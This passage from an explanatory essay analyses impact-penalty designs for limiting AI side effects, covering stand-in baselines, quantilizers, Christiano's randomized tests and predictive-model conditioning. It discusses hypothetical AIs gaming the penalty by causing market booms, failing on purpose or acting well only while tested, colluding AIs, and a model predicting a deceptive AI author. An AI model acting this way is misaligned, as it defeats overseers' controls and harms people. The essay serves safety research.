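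Armstrong and Levinstein omit the remedy. Their formulas use the same O on both sides of the comparison, so Dewey's objection applies to them as written.

### Asking for one bit at a time

The commenter's simpler suggestion was to keep the messages very short. The designers ask n questions, each about a single bit, instead of one question with an n-bit answer. The gas produces the correct bit half the time by chance, so a correct bit is little evidence of a hidden cause.

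This helps only if the designers treat the earlier answers as background when they compare worlds for the next one. If a single penalty covers the whole string, the gas still has to produce every bit correctly by chance, and the probability is 2<sup>−n</sup> again. Each question therefore needs its own start signal and its own penalty, so a kilobyte takes 8,192 rounds. Larger pieces would be more practical. If the probability of a stray start is one in 10<sup>12</sup>, 33-bit pieces keep the odds that a stray start explains a correct piece below 1 in 100, and a kilobyte takes 249 pieces. But nobody knows the probability of a hidden cause, and if it were one in a thousand, the same standard would allow only 3 bits per piece.

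Another commenter warned that splitting the answer could let AIs working on separate parts of a problem collude, so that their short outputs added up to one complex message. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize the general risk that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but describe this as a patch.

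### Conditioning and intervening

Dewey's objection depends on treating the message as evidence about where it came from. We can also imagine a world containing that message without inferring anything about its origin.

Conditioning on an event means considering only the possible worlds where it happens and asking what else is true in them. If everyone in the street is carrying an umbrella, it is probably raining, because umbrellas are more common in worlds with rain. Intervening means setting something from outside, and handing out umbrellas on a dry morning does not make rain more likely. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) draws the general distinction between what we would find if a variable happened to have a certain value and what we would find if we gave it that value.

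The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(V = v) for setting a variable V to the value v. His paper *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* explains the operation as surgery on a causal model, which is a set of mechanisms that each determine one variable from its direct causes. We replace the mechanism that normally determines V with the fixed value v, leave every other mechanism alone, and work out the consequences.

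A short example in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) fits the gas almost exactly. A hidden cause is present with probability p. Two other variables both copy it, and neither affects the other. Let the hidden cause be a secret AI, and let the other two variables be a sensible message on the wire and a trace on a distant computer. Then:

$$P(\text{trace} \mid \text{message}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{trace} \mid do(\text{message})) = p$$

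Someone who observes the message can be certain that the AI exists, and therefore that the trace does too. If they write the message onto the wire themselves, they learn nothing about the AI, so the probability of the trace doesn't change.

To estimate the comet baseline with an intervention, the AI would disconnect the wire from everything upstream, write the coordinates onto it, and predict what follows. Hidden causes keep their prior probabilities however long the message is, so the expected ratios stay at 1 and 810 even for a kilobyte message. The designers no longer need the gas to make the baseline possible, because an intervention can set a message that no existing process would have typed.

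In a footnote about the start event, Armstrong and Levinstein say that a causal or counterfactual reading may be preferable for anyone interested in what X causes rather than what it is evidence for, but that they will use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. For the start signal, this simplification makes little difference. A random fluctuation blocks the signal, and as long as nothing else influences the fluctuation, we learn nothing about the rest of the world from it. Conditioning and intervening then give the same answer, as they do in a randomized trial. Conditioning on the message can give a different answer, because a sensible message has many possible causes that are more likely than chance. If the designers could specify Õ so that it really excluded all manipulation of the gas, conditioning on it would give the same answer as intervening.

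The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar idea while trying to explain what makes a sentence such as "if you had taken the bet, you would have won" true. For Lewis, it is true if you win in the closest possible worlds where you take the bet. But if the laws of nature are deterministic, a different choice today seems to require a different past, all the way back. Lewis avoided this by letting the closest world share our past until just before the choice, when a small miracle, a local violation of our laws, leads to the different choice. Pearl identifies these miracles with the surgery of the do-operator. The fluctuation in Armstrong's gas has a similar role, but it breaks no laws, though it is extremely rare.

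The miracle can itself cause problems. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses a bet that pays out only if something violates the actual laws of nature. Suppose you decline it. According to Lewis's theory, the closest world where you accept contains a miracle, so you would have won, which is odd because the bet is hopeless. The miracle was supposed to change only whether you accept, but it also changes whether the bet pays out, and anyone in that world who is watching for miracles will notice it.

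### What an intervention leaves unsolved

Armstrong later compared several kinds of counterfactual in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, using a murder trial as the example. A journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if this were false. The jurors can intervene by setting the brawl to "did not happen" and cutting its links to whatever would have caused it. But they still remember what the journalist said and how the judge reacted, and they must explain both. The best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy against the accused, which would imply that the accused is innocent, a conclusion the judge didn't intend.

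An intervention stops us from inferring the causes of the fact it changes, but we can still infer causes from later observations that are held fixed. Armstrong's penalty for the comet AI avoids this problem because it fixes only the message and the background before the start signal. The conspiracies would return if the designers also fixed something downstream, such as a later report that the AI had been working properly. Armstrong also objects that the answer depends on the direction of the causal arrows, which most physical laws allow to be drawn either way. That seems less serious for a message on a wire, where the order of events is clear.

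An intervention also doesn't exclude an AI that starts because of the message. One commenter on the 2013 post imagined coordinates aiming the laser at the wire that switches the AI on. Those coordinates would have the same effect in the baseline, so it would again contain an AI.

The people in the baseline are harder to deal with. Any good model will predict that they think about what they read on the wire. As long as the sealed room hides whether the AI started, they will assume the AI sent the message. Since they already have their answer, they will have no reason to try starting it again.

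But suppose somebody checks a log and discovers that the signal failed. The perfect coordinates now have no known source. Governments might search for a secret AI, physicists might start doubting thermodynamics, and some people might decide that they live in a simulation. If the AI expects such a reaction, its baseline is a world in turmoil. It could then cause some turmoil without penalty, and would be penalized for a calm future.

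In *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015), Armstrong took up the related problem of how people react to a failed start. They might decide that, since something so improbable has happened, all their models must be wrong, and behave wildly. Or they might be embarrassed and just turn the AI on anyway. Armstrong's solution is to send the start signal through two stages. The first, Y, lets it through 99% of the time. The second, X, blocks it only with a tiny probability ε. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, so they assume it was the first:

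$$P(\neg Y \mid \neg Y \text{ or } \neg X) \approx 1 - 100\varepsilon$$

If ε is one in a million, they will be about 99.99% sure that nothing remarkable has happened. A failure rate of one in a hundred is also high enough to plan for, so they can commit in advance not to restart the AI immediately. The AI still uses ¬X to define its baseline, but the people it predicts act as if they were in a ¬Y world. Armstrong adds that the method can't be used if ¬X is itself a disaster, such as the release of a dangerous AI.

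Armstrong and Levinstein point to this method for people who start to doubt their probability estimates. It deals with the AI's failure to start, which a routine fault explains, but leaves people just as puzzled about how the right coordinates got onto the wire. To explain the message, the baseline needs an ordinary source of sensible messages, such as a human in the room.

### The same argument about language models

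Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a closely related argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a capable language model as a predictor of the world, and a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world produced it. If the prompt is the opening of a brilliant research paper, the model must infer who would have written it. They compare this to working out who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players would most likely have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, as AI improves, a request for outstanding text makes an AI author more likely, and the model then predicts what that AI would write. If the predicted AI is malign, its "solution" to a problem may be an attempt to manipulate the reader.

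The arithmetic is the same as in Dewey's objection, with human authors in place of the gas. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a malign superintelligence could fake any observation, so the observation has a probability near 1 if such an AI exists. If humans would produce the requested text with a lower probability than the model assigns to such an AI already existing, the AI is the better explanation and the prompt is unsafe. This limits how improbable a prompt can be, just as the probability of a stray start limits how long a message can be.

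Several of their proposed remedies also have counterparts in Armstrong's setting. Developers could train only on human text, hoping that the model learns never to predict an AI author. But a malign AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants, much as an alien could steer the gas. Users could split a task into many modest requests and run them in parallel. They couldn't safely feed one output into the next prompt, because a year of research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research taking a year. And if each run has an independent probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, they should expect to encounter one after about 1/p runs. Users could also request only what humans would be likely to write.

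Armstrong's Õ has no direct equivalent for language models, because a prompt can only specify what an observer would see, not what caused it. In an impact penalty, the hidden AI only corrupts a comparison, but a language model may output what it predicts the hidden AI would write.

The evidence for this is thin. Hubinger and colleagues show an article about the future of AI that an early version of GPT-3.5 wrote and then attributed to "an AI writer". When they had the model give the author before the article, it named a person. They warn that the model's training to follow instructions may have biased it toward calling itself an AI. The article was also quite bland, so it is little evidence about text of exceptional quality.

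No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether asking for better text makes a model more likely to predict an AI author. Two papers from November 2026 bear on parts of the argument. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a human or an AI had written each of about 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts in English. The best models can therefore tell human and AI authors apart, as the argument requires. But they cited hedged assertions and explicitly stated morals as signs of an AI, and precise technical detail as a sign of a human, rather than citing the quality of the text. The study also used documents such as student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, not work beyond human ability.

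Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that a model can contain information about authorship without using it in its answers. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six open-weight models and their post-trained versions. The probes separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. When Laubrock told the models how common AI texts were, the base models adjusted their answers less than Bayes' rule requires, and most of the post-trained models adjusted theirs too much. This counts against treating such models as the ideal reasoners described in the argument, although a model's stated guess about an author may differ from the kind of author it predicts when it continues a text. Researchers could test that more directly by requesting work of increasing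 quality and using similar probes to see whether the internal signs of an AI author also increase.

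## Comparing the AI's success with the success of a human, a chatbot or a random pick

A gas almost never types anything sensible, so Armstrong and Levinstein also consider equipping the box with a stand-in that answers the question if the AI's start signal fails. They suggest a real human, a less intelligent AI, a chatbot, a random selection of internet messages, or a whole brain emulation, which is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Anyone reading the wire would then expect a coherent answer whether or not the AI started.

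People outside the box must not learn afterwards who wrote the answer. A human who left the box and gave interviews would reveal it at once, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using someone who is about to die or has sworn eternal silence. Armstrong's post *The AI, the best human advisor*, which works out the emulation version, suggests a volunteer willing to die or take amnesia pills.

If the penalty covers the message, the AI does best by sending exactly what the stand-in would have sent, because any better answer would be evidence that the AI was on. Even a superintelligence would then give only ordinary human advice. If the designers exempt the message, as in the comet example, it can again contain anything. Armstrong proposes holding the result of the advice fixed while the penalty still covers its wording.

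### Holding the result fixed instead of the words

In the emulation post, the task is to make the designers ten million dollars within a year. The designers run the emulation fast, giving it three weeks of subjective time to think. Armstrong supposes that the emulation's advice has a 0.1% chance of making them that rich, while the AI's advice would almost certainly do so. If the designers follow the advice and get rich, the odds that the AI wrote it rise by a factor of about 1,000. The penalty excludes this factor and counts only the additional evidence that the AI was on, given that the designers got rich.

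The baseline is therefore a world in which the emulation succeeded through unusual luck. Armstrong hopes that a sensible person with three weeks to think will almost never write a message that fills the universe with self-replicating machines, whether or not the message also makes money. If the AI's world has to resemble the baseline, the AI can't send such a message either.

"Getting rich" is hard to define for an AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein replace it with a success announcement, A. If the designers' fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they announce that the AI's advice was good. Putting A in place of the message O in the earlier formula gives:

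$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, A) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, A) \right|$$

The total variation distance is a better measure than the largest gap, for the reasons given earlier. From here on, d stands for the total variation distance.

Comparing the AI's success with one that a human could plausibly have had also answers most of Dewey's objection. Suppose again that a stray event starts the AI once in 10<sup>12</sup> blocked signals. If the stand-in succeeds once in a thousand times, a success with the signal blocked is about a billion times more likely to come from the stand-in than from a hidden AI. The length of the message no longer matters, because the comparison doesn't require any particular text.

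### Why the announcement can be crude

Armstrong and Levinstein use A to pick out which AI-free worlds belong in the baseline, not as the AI's goal. An AI whose goal was to bring about A would be very dangerous, because it could forge the announcement, bribe the person who makes it or take over the radio station. In the baseline worlds, no superintelligence is trying to bring A about, so people who make the announcement have nearly always got rich. The AI's world has to resemble these worlds in every measured variable, including the designers' bank balance. If the AI forges the announcement and leaves the designers poor, its world will look quite unlike the baseline.

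This works only if false announcements are much rarer than real successes, so the announcement has to be more accurate when real success is less likely. Suppose the stand-in makes the designers rich one time in a thousand, but an accounting error or a prank leads to a false announcement one time in ten thousand. About 9% of the baseline's announcements are then false, and the AI can leave the designers poor in 9% of the cases where its own success is announced without any penalty.

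For some tasks, no announcement would be useful. A commenter on the emulation post liked the idea of limiting an AI to what a very lucky and intelligent human could do, and suggested asking such an AI for a better approach to building safe AI. The designers could check a bank balance after a year, but they might not be able to recognize a correct theory of AI safety, and a persuasive but wrong theory could lead to the same announcement.

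### From an emulation to a random stock pick

*Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, October 2015) replaced the brain emulation with a chatbot. The emulation had only ensured that something other than the AI could credibly have written the answer, and for short answers, a chatbot with access to a large body of human text could do that. For investment advice, the designers could restrict the chatbot's vocabulary or train it on financial news. The AI then acts as the "luckiest chatbot" instead of the best human advisor. Nobody has to wait for brain emulation, and the designers can calculate the odds more precisely. Chatbots have since become much more capable, so their answers are more credible, but it is also less safe to assume that they are harmless.

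For some questions, the stand-in can be even simpler. If the designers want to know which of a thousand stocks will rise most in the coming year, a program can pick one at random. A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others, and its probability with the AI off is exactly 1 in 1,000. Choosing one of a thousand names takes about 10 bits, too few to contain a hidden program. Armstrong also suggested asking internet users to submit answers. The AI would choose the best one, or a program would choose one at random if the AI was off.

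An exact probability matters because the AI and the hypothetical investigator who looks for evidence of the AI both estimate how often the stand-in would succeed, and their estimates have to agree. Armstrong expected the emulation scheme to work if they did, and left the case of disagreement for later. Two reasoners are unlikely to disagree about the odds in a fair draw from a thousand names, though they could easily disagree about a simulated person's investment skill.

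Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI in this design as a "probability pump". It raises the probability of a result that could have happened anyway by choosing the best advice that the stand-in might have given. In the stock example, it raises the chance of picking the winner from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

One reader of the emulation post asked why the designers wouldn't just limit the AI's computing power. Another participant replied that nobody knows how limits on computing power translate into limits on ability, and that an AI could build a second AI without the restrictions. The first reader said a sealed box would prevent this because a second AI inside it would use the same limited resources. But the impact penalty is meant for an AI that could leave the box.

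### How much danger a successful AI can add

Armstrong and Levinstein want P(A|¬X), the chance of success with the AI off, to be "not too low". A world where the goal is achieved without the AI is then not very unusual, so a world with the AI that resembles it shouldn't be very unusual either. They don't quantify the remaining danger, but we can do so with a short derivation.

Let E be a catastrophe that the measured variables would register. By the definition of total variation distance, no event can be more than d likelier in one distribution than in the other, so:

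$$P(E \mid X, A) \le P(E \mid \neg X, A) + d$$

The AI-free worlds with both a catastrophe and a success can't be more probable than all the AI-free worlds with a catastrophe. This gives:

$$P(E \mid \neg X, A) = \frac{P(E \text{ and } A \mid \neg X)}{P(A \mid \neg X)} \le \frac{P(E \mid \neg X)}{P(A \mid \neg X)}$$

Putting the two together:

$$P(E \mid X, A) \le \frac{P(E \mid \neg X)}{P(A \mid \neg X)} + d$$

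Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million with the AI off, and the stand-in succeeds one time in a thousand. Then, if the AI succeeds, the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a thousand, plus d. In the table, the one-in-a-million figure stays fixed and the stand-in's chance of success varies.

| Source of the answer if the AI is off | Chance of success | Limit on the probability of catastrophe |
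|---|---|---|
| A stand-in with an easy target | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 + d |
| A random pick among 1,000 stocks | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 + d |
| A stand-in at Armstrong's suggested minimum | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 + d |
| A gas typing 20-bit coordinates | about 1 in a million | none |

Armstrong suggested the minimum of 1 in 10,000 because, as the probability gets too small, "odd events start happening". The table shows another reason for a minimum. As the target gets more ambitious, the stand-in succeeds less often, and a larger share of its successes could involve a catastrophe.

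The limit also depends on d, which the penalty discourages but doesn't force to zero. Suppose success is worth u = 1, staying idle scores 0, and the penalty is μ times d. The AI will act whenever d is below 1/μ, so the designers need a μ of at least 1,000 to keep d from adding more than one in a thousand to the limit. They also have to trust the AI's estimate of d.

### A lucky human plan can be a terrible one

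A commenter on the emulation post accepted that a human advisor wouldn't take over the universe, but pointed out that a human plan could make the designers rich through a market crash or a civil war. In the commenter's view, the 0.1% figure sets a tradeoff, because designers who accept less probable results get more effective advice but also a greater risk of harm.

The derivation supports this. Suppose the emulation makes the designers rich in one run out of a thousand, and one in ten of these successes comes from a plan that bets on a crash and then causes it. Such plans occur in only one run out of ten thousand, but the formula would let an AI crash the market in up to a tenth of its own successes without any penalty, since 0.0001 divided by 0.001 is 0.1.

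Using submitted answers as the baseline carries the same risk. If a thousand people each send in a plan, and the only plan that works involves a crime, then every success in the baseline involves a crime. The designers could have somebody check the plans first, but then the safety would come from the check rather than from the baseline.

Another commenter doubted that a human mind was safe, because a human with an AI's power might be as dangerous as the AI. Armstrong's argument assumes only that a person with three weeks to think is very unlikely to be able to write one message that starts a takeover. This limits the worst outcomes, but it doesn't prevent plans that ordinary people could devise.

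### Worlds where nobody announces success

The formula with A compares successes only with successes. If the AI is on and the announcement never comes, the formula doesn't compare the AI's world with anything. This is a serious omission, because many catastrophes would prevent the announcement. For example, if everybody dies in March, nobody can announce in December that the advice was good.

The full probability of a catastrophe with the AI on has two parts:

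$$P(E \mid X) = P(A \mid X)\,P(E \mid X, A) + P(\neg A \mid X)\,P(E \mid X, \neg A)$$

The earlier limit covers only the cases where the AI succeeds. To cover its failures, the designers need another penalty, based on the distance d′ between the AI's failures and the stand-in's. This comparison is much stricter. A random stock pick fails 99.9% of the time, so the baseline for failures is close to an ordinary year, and an AI that fails would have to leave the world looking as if a random pick had failed. By the same algebra, the probability of a catastrophe after a failure is at most about one in a million, plus d′.

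### The same limit in quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a very similar limit in a different way in her 2015 paper "Quantilizers". The paper also uses the stock market as an example, with an AI that tries to make money there regardless of whether it causes a crash. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 10%, and Taylor proved that its expected harm, of any kind that the utility function leaves out, is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100.

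The proof uses the fact that a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this as a lemma. Restricting the stand-in to its successes in Armstrong's baseline likewise makes any one world at most 1/P(A|¬X) times as likely as before. With q = 0.001, a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance under the quantilizer, the same increase as in the stock example.

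But the quantilizer's limit doesn't include d. The quantilizer stays within the limit automatically because it picks at random from the base distribution's actions. Armstrong's AI maximizes a weighted sum of success and resemblance, and a maximizer tends to settle on a single best message. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey warns about a related agent, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for actions common in the base distribution. Such an agent also tends to settle on one action, and if that action hides a large harm, nothing limits the expected loss.

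The stock example mostly avoids this, because only one of the thousand names can win and the AI has no other choice to make. With free text, thousands of different plans might succeed, and the AI would choose the same one every time. If the measured variables distinguish the plans, d is close to 1 and the AI is better off staying idle. If they don't, the AI can pick any of them, including one with harms that the variables don't capture. An AI with d equal to zero on every detail would have to draw its plans at random from the stand-in's successes, which would make it much like a quantilizer.

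This also affects a condition in Armstrong's emulation post, which requires the emulation to have had at least a 0.01% chance of writing the AI's message. No particular page of text is that likely, because a person could phrase the same advice in so many ways. The condition makes sense only for groups of messages with the same meaning, and someone would have to define those groups.

### Where the quantilizer's limit fails

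Taylor's limit concerns hidden costs, and Carey shows that it guarantees much less if actions can also have large hidden benefits. Suppose one in a thousand of the stand-in's messages starts a war and another one in a thousand prevents one. On average, consulting the stand-in seems harmless. But if the messages that start wars are also the ones that make money, the successes include every message that starts a war and none that prevents one. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the base distribution guarantees anything.

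MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, and the stock example shows why. One pick can make a particular name 1,000 times as likely as a random draw would, so two picks can make a particular pair of names a million times as likely. If one pair would set off a disaster, random picks would select it once in a million tries, but an AI could select it every time and stay within the limit on each pick.

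Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty reward functions. The first rewarded a car between two hills for being far to the right rather than for reaching the finish. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward rather than for moving forward. The third let a pinball player keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Carey trained the quantilizers on 901 human demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

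Ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which learn by maximizing reward, exploited the fault in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation of the human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave any guarantee. The experiments suggest that restricting an optimizer to human-like actions can reduce this kind of exploitation, but they don't test the limit on rare catastrophes. LessWrong's glossary entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

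### An AI that causes booms

Holding success fixed penalizes an advisor for being more capable, even when its plans aren't malicious and the variables are well chosen. A weak advisor needs luck to succeed, so the worlds where it succeeds are unusually lucky. A strong advisor also succeeds in ordinary worlds, and the penalty counts that difference as an impact.

Suppose the designers want a tenfold return within a year, and the stand-in picks a stock at random. A market boom has a probability of 0.2. The random pick succeeds with a probability of 0.004 in a boom and 0.00025 otherwise, so its overall chance of success is:

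$$0.2 \times 0.004 + 0.8 \times 0.00025 = 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001$$

Booms account for 0.0008 of that total. The last column of the table describes an AI that always finds a winning stock and leaves the market alone. All the numbers are invented.

| Market | Probability | Share of the random pick's successes | Share of the AI's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| No boom | 80% | 20% | 80% |

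The AI has only given good advice, but d is already 0.6. It can bring d down to zero by making booms happen 80% of the time, as long as they look like natural ones. With u = 1 for a success and μ = 1, the honest AI scores 0.4 and the AI that causes booms scores 1. A larger μ increases the honest AI's penalty. At μ = 1,000, which is needed to keep d small enough for the catastrophe limit, the penalty would be 600, and the honest AI would do better by staying idle.

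The AI could also reduce d by failing on purpose. If it succeeded in every boom but only one time in 16 otherwise, booms would make up 80% of its successes. But it would then succeed only 25% of the time, so causing booms is the better strategy.

Armstrong and Levinstein's version of the stock example happens to avoid the flaw. In their version, the announcement is that the chosen stock beat all the others, and exactly one stock does that in any market. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that stock whether the market rises or falls, so its success gives no information about the market. But in a bad year, even the best of the thousand stocks may lose money.

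For goals that can't be defined by rank, the designers could compare booms with booms and quiet years with quiet years, and separately penalize the AI for changing how often booms occur. They would have to do the same for every other condition that makes the stand-in's success easier, such as low interest rates or a new invention, and they might not think of them all. An intervention wouldn't help, because it would put the announcement into worlds where the advice had usually failed, so the designers would usually be announcing wealth they didn't have.

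### Luck in reinforcement learning

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning when agents learn by imitating successful past behaviour. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines agents that receive a target score and choose the actions that went with such scores in their training data. In a game of chance, the highest scores may belong to reckless players who happened to win, so an agent that aims for a high score learns to gamble. The paper's method, ESPER, groups similar runs and labels each with the group's average score, so that a lucky run no longer counts as a skilful one. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes these failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and what the designer wants to improve. When the two match, it finds that imitating success is cautious and errs by changing the agent's behaviour too little.

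Those agents mistake luck for skill when they choose their own actions. In Armstrong's design, the luck is in the baseline, and the AI has a reason to reproduce it. A quantilizer avoids this error because it ranks actions by expected utility before anyone knows how the market will turn out.

This research also gives a reason to keep the stand-in fixed. Designers might be tempted to take an AI that imitates the stand-in's successes, make it the next stand-in, and repeat. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that repeated updates of this kind lead to an optimal policy in a broad class of decision problems. That is good news for a robot learning to grasp a cup, but it would remove the restraint that the stand-in was supposed to provide. If P<sub>0</sub>(m) is the original stand-in's probability of sending message m, its probability after n rounds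 is proportional to:

$$P_0(m)\,P(A \mid m)^n$$

Suppose the stand-in proposes a quiet investment plan a thousand times as often as a plan that crashes the market, but the quiet plan works half the time and the crash plan always works. After ten rounds, the two plans are about equally likely. After twenty, the crash plan is about a thousand times as likely as the quiet one.

### Christiano's randomized tests

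The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought most of this setup was unnecessary. In a comment on Armstrong's chatbot post, he wrote that the natural approach is to have the AI and a human each produce an answer, and to reward the AI if an evaluator can't tell which is which. As far as he could see, Armstrong's comparison of whole worlds served only to prevent side effects. He wasn't optimistic about using it for that either, but he proposed a more direct method that involves choosing at random among five procedures.

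| Share of runs | What happens | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nobody runs the AI | Side effects |
| 1% | The AI runs, and the designers shred its answer | Side effects |
| 1% | The AI and a human both answer, an evaluator sees the AI's answer, and the designers shred both | Resemblance to a human |
| 1% | The same, but the evaluator sees the human's answer | Resemblance to a human |
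| 96% | People use the AI's answer | Nothing |

The AI gets one penalty if a hypothetical observer could tell runs without the AI from runs in which its answer is shredded. Since nobody receives an answer in either case, any difference must come from something else the AI did, such as copying itself to another computer. The AI gets another penalty if the evaluator can tell its answers from the human's. Christiano argued that large enough penalties would force the AI to imitate human answers and affect the world only through them. This design doesn't require anyone to sit in a box or die, and the questions don't have to be multiple choice.

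The scheme works only if the AI can't tell which procedure it is in, because otherwise it could behave well during the tests and do as it liked in the other 96% of runs. Christiano's essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a similar arrangement in which the AI commits to its answer before anyone decides whether to check it. The human also tries to work in a way that the AI can copy, because a weak AI may not be able to imitate a person's usual methods. The pair can then do only what both can do in the same way, so they achieve nothing if they have no method in common.

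A perfect imitator would be no more useful than the human, and this problem led Armstrong to hold success fixed. How much the AI can outperform the human depends on the evaluator. An evaluator who can't predict the stock market can't distinguish the winning stock from a human's guess, so the AI could name the winner every time without being caught. It could just as easily name a stock whose purchase would set off a crash. Ryan Carey, who later ran the quantilizer experiments, replied that the most obvious way to avoid inhuman behaviour was a multiple-choice AI with options suggested by humans. He noted, however, that Christiano expected a combination of imitation and optimization to work better.

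Armstrong's comparison also covers what happens when people follow the AI's advice, which Christiano's two tests don't measure because the designers shred every answer they test. A plan that causes a crash passes both of Christiano's tests if it reads like ordinary human advice, but it adds to the penalty in Armstrong's design if the stand-in's successes rarely involve a crash.

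## Which way of reaching the goal the comparison should assume

When a human advisor or a random stock pick stands in for the AI, that stand-in determines how the goal would have been achieved without the AI. The goal-state version has no stand-in, and the designers specify only a condition, such as "nobody has cancer". Most conditions can come about in many ways, with very different consequences, so specifying the condition doesn't determine which world to compare with.

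Yudkowsky's example is an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. Whoever set the task wants people to notice the new colour and enjoy any benefits of pink cars. If the AI is penalised for those consequences, it might blur people's vision so that nobody notices. Exempting everything that follows from the cars being pink would remove that incentive, but it would also exempt harm caused by the way the AI painted them. For example, the AI might use self-replicating pink machines that go on to consume the biosphere.

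Designers could exempt the surprise because it is harmless and penalize the loss of the biosphere because it is bad. Yudkowsky objected that low impact was attractive because "few side effects" might be a much simpler idea than "no bad side effects", and a rule that has to recognize bad effects loses that simplicity. He tentatively suggested exempting typical effects instead. Most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, and only a few consume the biosphere, so the rule would exempt the noticing but not the loss of the biosphere. He was unsure whether this captured the distinction, and asked what measure over the ways of completing a task would make "most" and "few" rigorous.

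### Putting weights on the methods

A reference distribution is one such measure. It assigns a probability q<sub>i</sub> to each method i, and the baseline is a weighted mixture of the worlds where the AI is off and method i reached the goal:

$$P_{\text{ref}}(V) = \sum_i q_i \, P(V \mid \text{AI off, goal reached by method } i)$$

The penalty is the total variation distance d between this mixture and the AI's world. Suppose, for illustration, that the designers give spray paint a weight of 0.90, vinyl wrap 0.099 and replicators 0.001. If the measured variables show which method was used, an AI that always uses method i has a penalty of 1 − q<sub>i</sub>. The last column of the table shows what happens if the variables record only whether the owners notice and whether the biosphere survives.

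| Plan | Weight | Penalty if the variables reveal the method | Penalty if they record only those two consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray paint | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Vinyl wrap | 0.099 | 0.901 | 0.001 |
| Replicators | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Spray paint, with everyone's vision blurred | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Spray paint does best in both columns, and the AI gains nothing by hiding its work. But when the variables reveal the method, vinyl wrap is penalized nearly as much as the end of the biosphere, only because it is less common than spray paint. The expected ratio from the comet example separates the two better. For a single method it equals 1/q<sub>i</sub>, which is about 10 for the wrap and 1,000 for the replicators. Leaving the method out of the variables works better still, but it requires somebody to decide that the difference between paint and vinyl doesn't matter.

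The weights can easily change with the method used to set them. The ones above might describe what body shops do. A designer who instead counted physically possible designs might find far more kinds of replicating machine than kinds of spray can, and so give replicating machines more weight.

Requiring that all cars be pink also creates a problem. Suppose the original weights are the probabilities that someone would try each method, and that spray paint or vinyl would reach every car on Earth one time in a million, while replicators would succeed half the time. By Bayes' rule, if every car is pink, someone almost certainly used replicators.

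| Where the weights come from | Spray paint | Vinyl wrap | Replicators | Plan with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | Spray paint (0.10) |
| A count of possible designs | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Replicators (0.40) |
| Ordinary practice, given that every car is pink | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.998 | Replicators (0.002) |

The last row is Dewey's objection with an ambitious goal in place of a long message. Designers can avoid it by fixing the weights in advance, so that the AI doesn't update them on the fact that every car is pink, but they then need some other explanation of what the weights mean.

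### Setting a state that can arise in several ways

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they ask what would happen if a person had a certain weight or cholesterol level. Setting a person's cholesterol level is less simple than setting the comet message, which only requires writing a particular string onto a wire.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, consider two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one is high and the other is low. The risk is 0.1 when HDL is the high one and 0.8 when LDL is. The average risk in their imaginary population is 0.484, so a treatment that brings a person's total to medium could make heart disease much less likely or much more likely. They call such a manipulation ambiguous because the value of the total does not determine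 the values of the underlying causes.

"Nobody has cancer" is ambiguous in the same way. A baseline that specifies nothing else could be a world where every patient has been cured or one where everyone is dead, and a penalty that measures distance from the second world would favour an AI that kills everyone.

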